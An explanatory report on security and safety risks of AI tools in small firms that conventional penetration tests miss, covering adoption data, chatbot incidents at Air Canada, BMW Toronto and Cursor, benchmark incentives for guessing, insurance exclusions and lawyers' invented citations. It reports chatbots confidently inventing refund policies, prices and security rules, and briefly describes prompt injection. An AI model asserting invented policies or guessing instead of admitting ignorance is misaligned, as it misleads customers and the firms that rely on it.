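# Security and Safety Risks of AI in Small and Medium Enterprises That Penetration Tests Miss

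## What smaller firms use AI for and what a penetration test checks

The European Union defines a small or medium enterprise (SME) as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a yearly turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Other countries set different limits. *SME-TEAM* (Sarker, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites Australian figures for SMEs that include firms with up to 500 employees. In the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, SMEs make up over 99 per cent of companies and provide 60 per cent of business employment.

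Many of these firms now run chatbots, office assistants, hiring software and programming tools that contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces its answer piece by piece from the text it receives. Such software can promise a customer a refund that the firm does not offer, or delete a database, even when the firm's passwords and firewall work correctly. Firms commonly check their defences with a penetration test, an authorised and time-limited attempt to break into a system. A tester who finds no way in has learned very little about whether the AI software could cause such harm.

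### AI use by firm size

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025. That figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, according to *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* in The Brussels Times. The OECD (2026) reports a similar average for its members, 20.2 per cent, up from 8.7 per cent two years earlier. The gap between large and small firms grew from 23.4 percentage points in 2023 to 34.6 in 2025, according to *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026).

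National figures show the same pattern. The Dutch and Latvian figures in the table come from the two countries' statistics offices (CBS, in *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales*; Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026)). The American row comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who charted data the Census Bureau released on 22 October 2026, averaged over six fortnightly surveys (Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

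| Where and when | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.4% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Netherlands, 2025 (provisional) | 27% | 45% | 66% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% |
| United States, autumn 2026 | 23.8% (20–49 staff) | 27.9% (50–99 staff), 33.5% (100–249 staff) | 40.7% |

The rows are not exactly comparable because the American survey asks about the previous two weeks, and its wording changed in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Under the old wording, no size class in Willison's chart exceeded 13 per cent. Use is lower among firms with fewer than ten staff, at 14 per cent of Dutch firms with two to nine people and under 20 per cent of American firms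 with four or fewer.

The EU's Eurobarometer pollsters reported a much higher figure in October 2026, with 42 per cent of European SMEs and mid-sized companies using "AI and AM", according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). AM stands for algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers assign tasks, set schedules or judge performance, and not all of it contains AI. The sample also includes firms above the SME limit. The official figures in the table are a safer guide to AI use in SMEs, though they are probably too low because an owner who fills in the form may not know what staff paste into a chatbot.

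### The usual forms

The simplest form is a public chatbot, as when an employee pastes a letter into ChatGPT and asks for a better one. Office software that the firm already subscribes to may include an assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot, that can read the firm's mail and documents. New Zealand's cyber security agency and Australian partners wrote guidance for small businesses with these products and Google Gemini in mind (NCSC's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026)). A third-party chatbot may answer customers on the firm's website. Software bought for another purpose, such as sorting job applications, may gain an AI feature in an update. A programmer, or an owner who cannot program, may give work to a coding agent. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email, a database or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps.

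Few small firms use AI agents yet. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 75 per cent of respondents used off-the-shelf AI, 5 per cent used customised systems and 3.6 per cent used agents, mostly for multi-step tasks such as bookings and invoices. Of those with off-the-shelf tools, 70 per cent used them to write marketing content and 56 per cent to draft documents and reports. The survey reached its 2,018 firms through online platforms, and about three quarters of the answers on AI use came from Japan. In the sample, 61 per cent of firms used AI, far above the official rates, so if anything the survey overstates how much ordinary small firms use it.

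Someone usually reads marketing copy before it goes out, but nobody at the firm reads a customer service chatbot's reply before the customer does. Customer service was the most common use of AI in the Eurobarometer poll, at 47 per cent. In the same poll, 90 per cent of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated, but few owners would count a chatbot's reply about return times as a decision.

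### How such a system produces an answer

Take a bicycle shop with a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can return a helmet that she has worn once.

1. Before any customer arrives, the shop or its supplier has written a system prompt. These are standing instructions to the model, for instance to be polite and to discuss only the shop's products and orders.
2. When the question comes in, ordinary software searches the shop's own pages for passages that resemble it. It may find the returns page, or a blog post about helmets, or both. This step is retrieval.
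3. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the new question into one long text, the context. The model works from this text and from whatever patterns its training left in it.
4. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

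No step in this sequence compares the finished answer with the returns page. Somebody has to add that check, and a supplier may not have done so.

The pick in step four is normally partly random. Suppose the answer so far is "you can return it within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 90 per cent and "60" a probability of 6 per cent. If the correct figure is 30, about sixty out of every thousand customers whose answers reach that point will be told 60 days. Developers can often reduce the randomness so that the software nearly always picks the most likely piece. This makes both right and wrong answers repeat more reliably. Small changes in the customer's wording also change the context and therefore all the probabilities, so a good answer to one phrasing is only weak evidence that another phrasing will get a good answer.

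An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "look up order 5512", instead of a reply to the customer. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, perhaps dozens of times before the task ends. To act on another service, the software needs an access token, a string of characters that lets a program use that service with the rights assigned to the token. If the shop's token allows deleting orders as well as reading them, the model can request a deletion and the order system will accept it.

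The other forms differ in where the context comes from and what kind of model they use. With a public chatbot, the employee supplies most of the context by pasting it in. An office assistant retrieves context from the firm's mailboxes and files, which can include confidential material that nobody chose to put there. Hiring software sometimes uses an older kind of model that scores each applicant and writes no text.

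### What can go wrong

Five terms recur in the cases that follow. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that a model treats as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is hidden in content that the model reads. Data leakage means that confidential information reaches someone who should not have it, through an AI tool or its supplier. Bias means that a system systematically treats groups of people differently when the task does not justify it. An unsafe output is an answer that could harm the person who receives it.

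Only prompt injection requires an attacker. The other four can arise on an ordinary working day, from ordinary use by customers and staff.

### What a penetration tester does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the conventional method for penetration testing in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115). The guide divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

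During planning, the firm and the tester agree on which systems and techniques are in scope, on which dates the test will run, and whom to call if something breaks. Management authorises the work in writing, because the same acts without permission would be a crime in most countries. During discovery, the tester maps the machines and services within reach, notes their software versions, and compares these with databases of known weaknesses.

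A penetration test differs from an automated scan in its attack phase, when the tester tries to exploit weaknesses that a scanner would only report as possible. A tester who gets in as an ordinary user then tries to gain administrator rights and looks for more data and machines, often returning to the discovery phase with better access. NIST's guide also covers social engineering, in which the tester tries to trick staff into revealing a password or other useful information. The guide warns that penetration testing takes a lot of labour and skill and can damage the systems under test. The tester's report gives the evidence for each finding, how serious it is and how to fix it. A careful firm pays for a retest after making the repairs.

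The bicycle shop lets customers log in to see their invoices, and the web address of each invoice page ends in a number. In an ordinary finding, the tester logs in as one customer, changes 1041 to 1042 and reads another customer's name, address and purchases. The evidence is the request and the page that came back. The repair is a few lines of code that make the server check who owns an invoice before showing it. Anyone can repeat the request to confirm the flaw, and repeat it after the repair to confirm that the server refuses it.

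So the tester has clear criteria for success: unauthorised access, raised privileges, exposed data or disrupted service, though many firms forbid attempts at disruption on live systems. If she asks the shop's chatbot about the helmet and it answers "60 days", the answer meets none of these conventional criteria. It would count as a finding only under a wider meaning of "penetration", which some have proposed.

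*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the largest AI developers. It proposes that outside auditors examine unintended behaviour by AI systems, such as errors that harm the user, and information security, such as the theft of user data, as separate categories of risk. A small firm doesn't need such an elaborate audit, but the distinction still applies because a firm can do well in one category and poorly in the other.

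In practice the two overlap somewhat. A competent tester may find the chatbot's access token in the web page's code, or notice that the token grants far more access than the chatbot needs. A firm can also include the chatbot in the test's scope and ask the tester to attempt prompt injection. What the tester reports depends heavily on what the firm asked for, and a firm that has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to ask for it. Attacks carried out with AI, such as the automated and personalised phishing that Bianchini and colleagues describe, are a separate risk, and conventional testing remains useful against them.

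### What makes small firms different

Most small firms don't have penetration tests. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, only 7 per cent had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Thirteen per cent regularly reviewed which staff could access which systems, and 12 per cent gave formal security training. Fourteen per cent had no security measures, and another 32 per cent had only a few basic ones. Since the researchers found these firms through digital platforms, the average small firm may well have weaker security.

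Access reviews matter more for AI than the low figure might suggest. An office assistant typically searches everything its user can open. A shared salary folder may have been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, because no one looked for it, but the assistant searches it whenever someone asks about pay.

Many companies also lack expertise, which 48 per cent named as a barrier to using AI in the Eurobarometer poll. Sarker and colleagues argue that weak governance and limited security capability put SMEs at particular risk from hallucination, prompt injection and bias. Their perspective paper does not count incidents to show that small firms suffer more of them, but the argument seems plausible. A large company can have a security team, a lawyer and a procurement office review a new tool before anyone uses it, whereas in a firm of twelve people, the person who wants the tool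 often approves it too.

That person is also nearly always buying a finished product. The shop did not train the model, may never have seen the full system prompt, and often cannot tell which other companies handle its customers' questions. For this reason, the New Zealand guidance lists supply chain weaknesses among the main risks, alongside data leaks and unreliable or manipulated outputs. The supplier can also change the model or its instructions overnight. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditors with deep access to the developer, warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A shop owner who tried twenty questions on the chatbot in March has no such access and may not be told when the model changes in April.

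## A customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about the airline's cheaper fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family, and it gave a wrong answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute fifteen months later in a small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Lawyers in several countries have since discussed the decision as a guide to who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes.

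### The tribunal's decision

Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, which invited customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" to apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the same website, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests once the trip was over.

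Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day and, a few days later, a return ticket, both at the normal price. An Air Canada employee said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November. In February a representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

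Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and that its contract terms protected it. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The contract argument failed because Air Canada never supplied the terms.

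Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A customer who brings such a claim in Canada has to prove that

- the business owed the customer a duty of care,
- the business gave untrue or misleading information,
- it did so negligently,
- the customer reasonably relied on the information, and
- the customer lost money as a result.

The linked page showed that the chatbot's information was wrong. Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than another, or why they should have to compare them. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt had relied on the reply and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare. He was awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal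 fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does not establish why the chatbot gave that answer. Air Canada provided no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have contained a language model, or it may have been an older program that picks from prewritten replies, in which case an employee may have written the inaccurate reply. Nobody has established that the answer was a hallucination, though people often cite the case as an example of one. The cause doesn't affect the legal reasoning, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman regards the ruling as a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

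### How far the reasoning reaches

Air Canada is a large company, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. The law academic Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" and thought its analysis rather superficial (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) take it more seriously in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. They note that no reported South African case has tested the question, but think courts there could well reason the same way.

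Hedley's criticism has some merit. Rivers did not say what reasonable care with a chatbot would involve, such as how often to test it or whether a warning in the chat window would be enough. He also did not settle whether clear contract terms could protect a firm, because Air Canada never produced its own.

Still, very little of the reasoning depends on the company's size. It requires a business that deals with consumers, a chatbot on its website, and a customer who reasonably believed the answer. The bicycle shop from the previous section meets all these conditions. Size mattered only when Rivers called Air Canada a "sophisticated litigant" that should have known to file its contract. A shop owner might get more leniency on that point but would still have to pay for the helmet.

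### A car dealer and a software company

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on Zack Giacomelli, who faced an expensive repair and asked the dealership BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 X3. He received a text from "Quinn" offering C$27,162.79. According to the car website The Autopian, he countered with $28,000 and Quinn replied that it "sounds reasonable". Carscoops reports that he did not know Quinn was a chatbot.

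The sum was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). An employee noticed the error and phoned to withdraw the offer. The dealership then offered $20,000, according to the used-car dealers' association UCDA. The dealership reinstated the original offer, which was about $7,000 more than it had meant to pay, after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager said only human employees would handle buy-backs in future, the trade newsletter Automotive AI Summit reports.

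The UCDA believes that the dealership had no legal duty to pay, because Giacomelli countered with a higher figure instead of accepting the offer. The association represents dealers, but its argument follows ordinary contract law. Unlike Moffatt, Giacomelli had also not yet spent money because of the offer. So the dealership probably paid the extra $7,000 to end the bad publicity. A small firm that depends on local customers may well do the same, whatever its lawyer advises.

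The other company, Anysphere, makes the programming assistant Cursor. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) puts its annual revenue at about $100 million by April 2025, which is above the EU's turnover limit for an SME. That month, customers found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support why, and a chatbot called "Sam" replied by email, describing "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, although Cursor had no such rule.

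The customer posted about the email online, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the policy did not exist. He later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. The company fixed the problem, refunded the affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies, according to the technology site eWeek.

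Nobody has published a count of the cancellations, and Cursor recovered quickly. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025 investors valued the company at $29 billion and an AI help desk handled 80 per cent of support tickets from its own employees. Losing twenty customers would do much more harm to a firm with three hundred customers and no such growth.

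### Why models invent answers

Cursor's chatbot could have replied "I don't know" when asked why the logouts were happening. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models so often produce a specific answer instead.

The first reason is how a model learns from text. Spelling follows patterns that occur millions of times in the training text, so models rarely misspell words. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so if the text mentions it once or never, the model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning which date is correct. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn.

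Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on a model's error rate by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and sorting a list of half true statements and half random errors into true and false. A model that generates text also assigns a probability to every statement, so it can sort the list by accepting the statements it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's error rate in generating is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. When there is no pattern to learn, a model sorts little better than a coin flip, with an error rate near one half, so its error rate in generating is close to one.

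If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get an estimated 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. A shop's return period is a similar kind of fact, because "14 days", "30 days" and "60 days" all sound plausible and nothing in the training text shows which one this shop chose.

The second reason is how models are scored. After the first stage, developers train the model further and compare it with rivals on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, so a model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance whenever its guess has any chance of being right.

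Now suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point. A guess then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only if *p* is above 50 per cent. A higher penalty raises this threshold. The table gives the average score for a guess, and "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
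| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state such a penalty in the question. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so the penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent.

The same calculation applies to the bicycle shop. If a correct answer about returns saves €2 of staff time and a wrong promise costs €18, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Tuning a model to do well on tests that don't penalise wrong answers does little to train it to withhold answers below that threshold.

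The scoring argument explains why models keep guessing, but not how much of the guessing is due to scoring. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. They also mention other causes, such as falsehoods in the training text and questions unlike any in the training data. Their account fits the invented court cases that some lawyers have cited in filings, too.

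### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

With retrieval, the model can look up the shop's return period instead of producing it from memory. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. Retrieval should work best when the firm has a single up-to-date page that answers the question directly.

Cursor had no such page. The company had not yet worked out why its customers were losing their logins, so a search of its help pages could not have found the reason. At best it would have found a related page, perhaps one on account security. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring rewards guessing in cases like this, when a search does not produce a confident answer.

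At BMW Toronto, by contrast, the chatbot took a real figure from the conversation and used it for the wrong purpose, so more documents might not have helped. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of an error that search may not fix. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better models can therefore reduce such errors.

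Retrieval can also pass on the firm's own mistakes. If last year's returns page is still online, the search may find it and the chatbot may repeat the old policy. How much retrieval helps depends on the quality of the firm's pages and on what its customers ask, so a supplier's general accuracy figure is weak evidence of how accurate the chatbot will be for a particular firm.

### Regulators and insurers

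On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, published guidance on almost the same situation as Moffatt's. A business may be responsible under the Fair Trading Act if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The same applies to tools from an outside supplier, a point Rivers did not have to consider. "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," said Anne Callinan, the Commission's deputy chair.

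The guidance creates no new law. The maximum penalty under the Act is NZ$600,000 for a business and NZ$200,000 for an individual, and each breach can bring a separate penalty, though one wrong answer about a helmet is unlikely to bring a penalty near the maximum. The Commission advises businesses to find out where they use AI, test customer-facing tools such as chatbots regularly, review AI-written content before publishing it, keep records that support their claims, and train staff. This advice is a more practical description of care than anything in the Moffatt decision, but following it does not guarantee a defence in court.

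The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers warns that a chatbot can mislead customers about their legal right to a refund. The country's regulator has already sought large penalties from businesses that misstated those rights without using a chatbot.

A firm's insurance may not cover such mistakes. Many policies used to leave the question open because they did not mention AI. That began to change in the United States in 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover claims from other people. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many insurers use. The insurance trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the wording of the exclusions.

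| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers harms such as defamation. The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. This definition includes a customer-service chatbot. Presenters at an event covered by the insurance agents' association Big I pointed out that it also makes no distinction between a firm's own tools and a supplier's (Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*).

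These exclusions would have made little difference to a claim like Moffatt's. General liability insurance would probably not have paid anyway, because a customer who pays too much for a ticket has suffered no injury, property damage or defamation. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from a firm's mistakes, is more relevant, and some of its exclusions go much further. The insurer Berkley introduced one in 2025 that applies to any communication created with AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, and advises that customers may be able to negotiate such wording.

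The best available figures on uptake come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. There were none in mid-2025. Nearly all were for types of insurance that small businesses and contractors commonly buy. But these records are filings with state regulators, and one insurer can file in dozens of states, so they don't show how many firms have an exclusion in their policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped to write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. No leading court case has settled how to read the forms. An owner can find out more by searching the firm's policy for the words "artificial intelligence" at the next renewal.

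### What a penetration test would have reported

A conventional penetration test of Air Canada's chatbot would have examined the software that delivered its answers. The tester would have checked whether one visitor could read another's conversation, whether text typed into the chat window could run as code in an employee's browser, and whether the web page exposed an access token. The chatbot could have passed all these checks and still given Moffatt the same reply. To notice the error, the tester would have had to ask about bereavement fares and compare the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to.

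She might have done better at BMW Toronto. Some testers check business rules as well as technical weaknesses, for example whether a customer can change the price of an item in an online basket. Such a tester could have reported that the chatbot could send customers a price that no employee had approved. She would probably have found this through prompt injection, by trying to trick the chatbot into offering a bargain, whereas Giacomelli had only asked what his car was worth.

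At Cursor, a tester might well have examined the login system and found nothing wrong, since logging people out too often annoys them but doesn't give an attacker access. Nobody could have tested the chatbot in advance on a fault that did not exist yet, but anyone at the company could have asked it about a made-up problem, such as why invoices had turned green, and checked whether it admitted that it had no explanation.

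## Small law firms and court filings with invented cases

Published court decisions are the best public record of small professional firms relying on unchecked AI output. Opponents have strong reason to look up the cases a lawyer cites, and judges often describe in their decisions what went wrong. An error in an accountant's letter or a surveyor's report, by contrast, can go unnoticed in a client's file for years.

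### The Charlotin database

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected court decisions about filings with invented cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database listed 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026. The total was 712 about a year earlier, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner).

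Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a citation of a nonexistent case. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

Most entries concern people who represented themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving a lawyer and found 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. An entry can record nothing more than a warning. Where courts ordered a lawyer to pay, the median sum was $3,000. A federal judge in Oregon imposed the largest sum, about $110,000, on two lawyers for 23 invented citations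 and eight invented quotations (Fortune, 2026).

The database is still growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures may rise as older decisions come to light. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which is plausible, though the errors may also have become harder to spot. A US appeals court observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

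Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, cites an estimate that American state courts alone handle 66 million cases a year. It calls its own collection, which is smaller than Charlotin's, the "tip of the iceberg" because many errors go unnoticed and the parties correct others before any judge writes about them. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so no one can calculate an error rate from the database.

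### Why small firms dominate the record

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers were responsible. She downloaded it on 9 October 2025, kept the American cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, and read the court orders for all 114. She then looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing whether a lawyer worked alone.

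She counted 129 firms and government offices. Lawyers working alone made up 50.4 per cent and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 39.5 per cent, so about 90 per cent were small. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, tools from the legal publisher Westlaw in six, and Anthropic's Claude in five.

Whether small firms are more careless than larger ones depends on how much of the courts' work they do. If they sign 90 per cent of lawyers' filings in these courts, they would account for 90 per cent of the bad ones even if firms of every size made mistakes equally often. If they sign 75 per cent, their filings go wrong at three times the rate of larger firms' filings, and if they sign half, at nine times the rate. Pfefferkorn doesn't give the share, but she describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so the number of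 such practices probably explains a good part of her result.

Small firms may also be less able to check citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Many American court opinions are available only through paid databases. A large firm can pay for these and have a junior lawyer look up every citation before filing, so that errors never reach the public record.

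Small firms may also be caught more often. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56 per cent of Pfefferkorn's cases and the defendant's in 31 per cent. If small firms often sue companies represented by large firms, their filings may face closer scrutiny, though her data don't test this. Large firms have also filed invented cases, and her sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than a thousand lawyers.

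### From an AI research tool to a lost practice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance for small businesses describes a lawyer who submitted invented cases and lost the right to run a law practice. The guidance doesn't name him, but the details match a solicitor in Victoria whom the court called Mr Dayal. The guidance dates the episode to 2025, but the hearing took place in July 2024, and the regulator, not the court, imposed the penalty thirteen months later. Dayal was the principal of his own firm. The court withheld the firm's name, so outsiders can't easily establish its size.

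The law blog post *No, Just No* (2024) quotes both judgments at length. On 19 July 2024, Dayal was standing in for another firm, representing a husband in a family dispute. Judge Amanda Humphreys paused the hearing so the two sides could negotiate, and asked whether either lawyer had any earlier cases for her to read in the meantime. Dayal gave her a one-page list of four cases. He had generated the list and its summaries with an AI research tool in LEAP, his practice-management software, and neither he nor any other lawyer had checked them.

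Humphreys and her associates could not find the cases, and Dayal did not provide copies when the associates asked for them. When the hearing resumed, Humphreys asked whether AI had produced the list, and Dayal replied that LEAP contained AI. She had the husband speak to a duty lawyer about whether to keep Dayal for the day, and the husband kept him. She then adjourned the case and gave Dayal a month to respond to her proposal to refer him to the regulator.

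Dayal apologised, explained that he had not fully understood how the tool worked, and paid the other side's wasted costs. Humphreys referred him to the regulator anyway on 27 August 2024. She said that the regulator should know about such conduct as more lawyers use AI, and that her purpose was not to punish him.

The regulator changed his practising certificate on 19 August 2025. The Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025) sets out the exact terms:

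- He may no longer practise as a principal or operate his own law practice.
- He may no longer handle trust money, which lawyers hold on behalf of clients.
- He may practise only as an employee, under supervision for two years.
- He and his supervisor must report to the Board every quarter during those two years.

For the owner of a firm, this is far worse than a $3,000 fine.

A penetration tester at Dayal's firm might have found a weak password on the LEAP account or a client file that outsiders could open. The tester would have had no reason to ask the research tool for family law cases, and a tool that invents cases can still be secure. The firm could not have fixed the supplier's software. It needed a rule that staff look up every case before giving a list to a judge.

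Dayal had at least used a product made for lawyers. Such products usually add retrieval, which reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. Pfefferkorn cites a paper by researchers, several of them her colleagues at Stanford, who found high levels of hallucination in every tool they studied, including research tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw. Newer versions have probably improved, but the court that heard Dayal's case, the FCFCOA, now tells court users in its *Practice Direction* not to assume that a tool is reliable because it is paid or commercial.

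### Why people miss the errors

Nobody reviewed Dayal's list, but a lawyer in a 2025 Australian immigration case tried to check his research. He used Claude to do the research and then asked Microsoft Copilot to validate it. Some of the cases in his documents did not exist, and others did not support his arguments. He admitted to the court that he had developed "an overconfidence in relying on AI Tools", according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. He had to refund his client's costs in full and pay A$8,371.30 towards the costs of the case.

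When the court in *Mata* asked the lawyers for copies of the missing opinions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented and that contained further false citations.

An invented citation is hard to notice because it looks like a real one. It has two plausible surnames, a year and the right abbreviation for the court. Readers normally take correct form and confident prose as signs of a careful writer, but a language model produces both whether or not the case exists.

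*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reports an experiment on the effect of relying on AI-generated text. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. One task was a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, although a careful reader could solve it from the figures and interview notes supplied. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

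On other tasks, which suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work, so they had good reason to trust it most of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date and the researchers chose the difficult task on purpose, so the gap doesn't predict how often people make mistakes with current models. But these skilled professionals had the evidence in front of them, and many still accepted an answer that they would probably have rejected on their own.

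Checking citations also uses up the time that AI saves, so much of the apparent saving comes from not reading the cited cases. Suppose a lawyer saves four hours on a document with twenty citations. Looking up each one might take a minute, or twenty minutes in all. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take fifteen minutes, or five hours in all, which is more than the lawyer saved.

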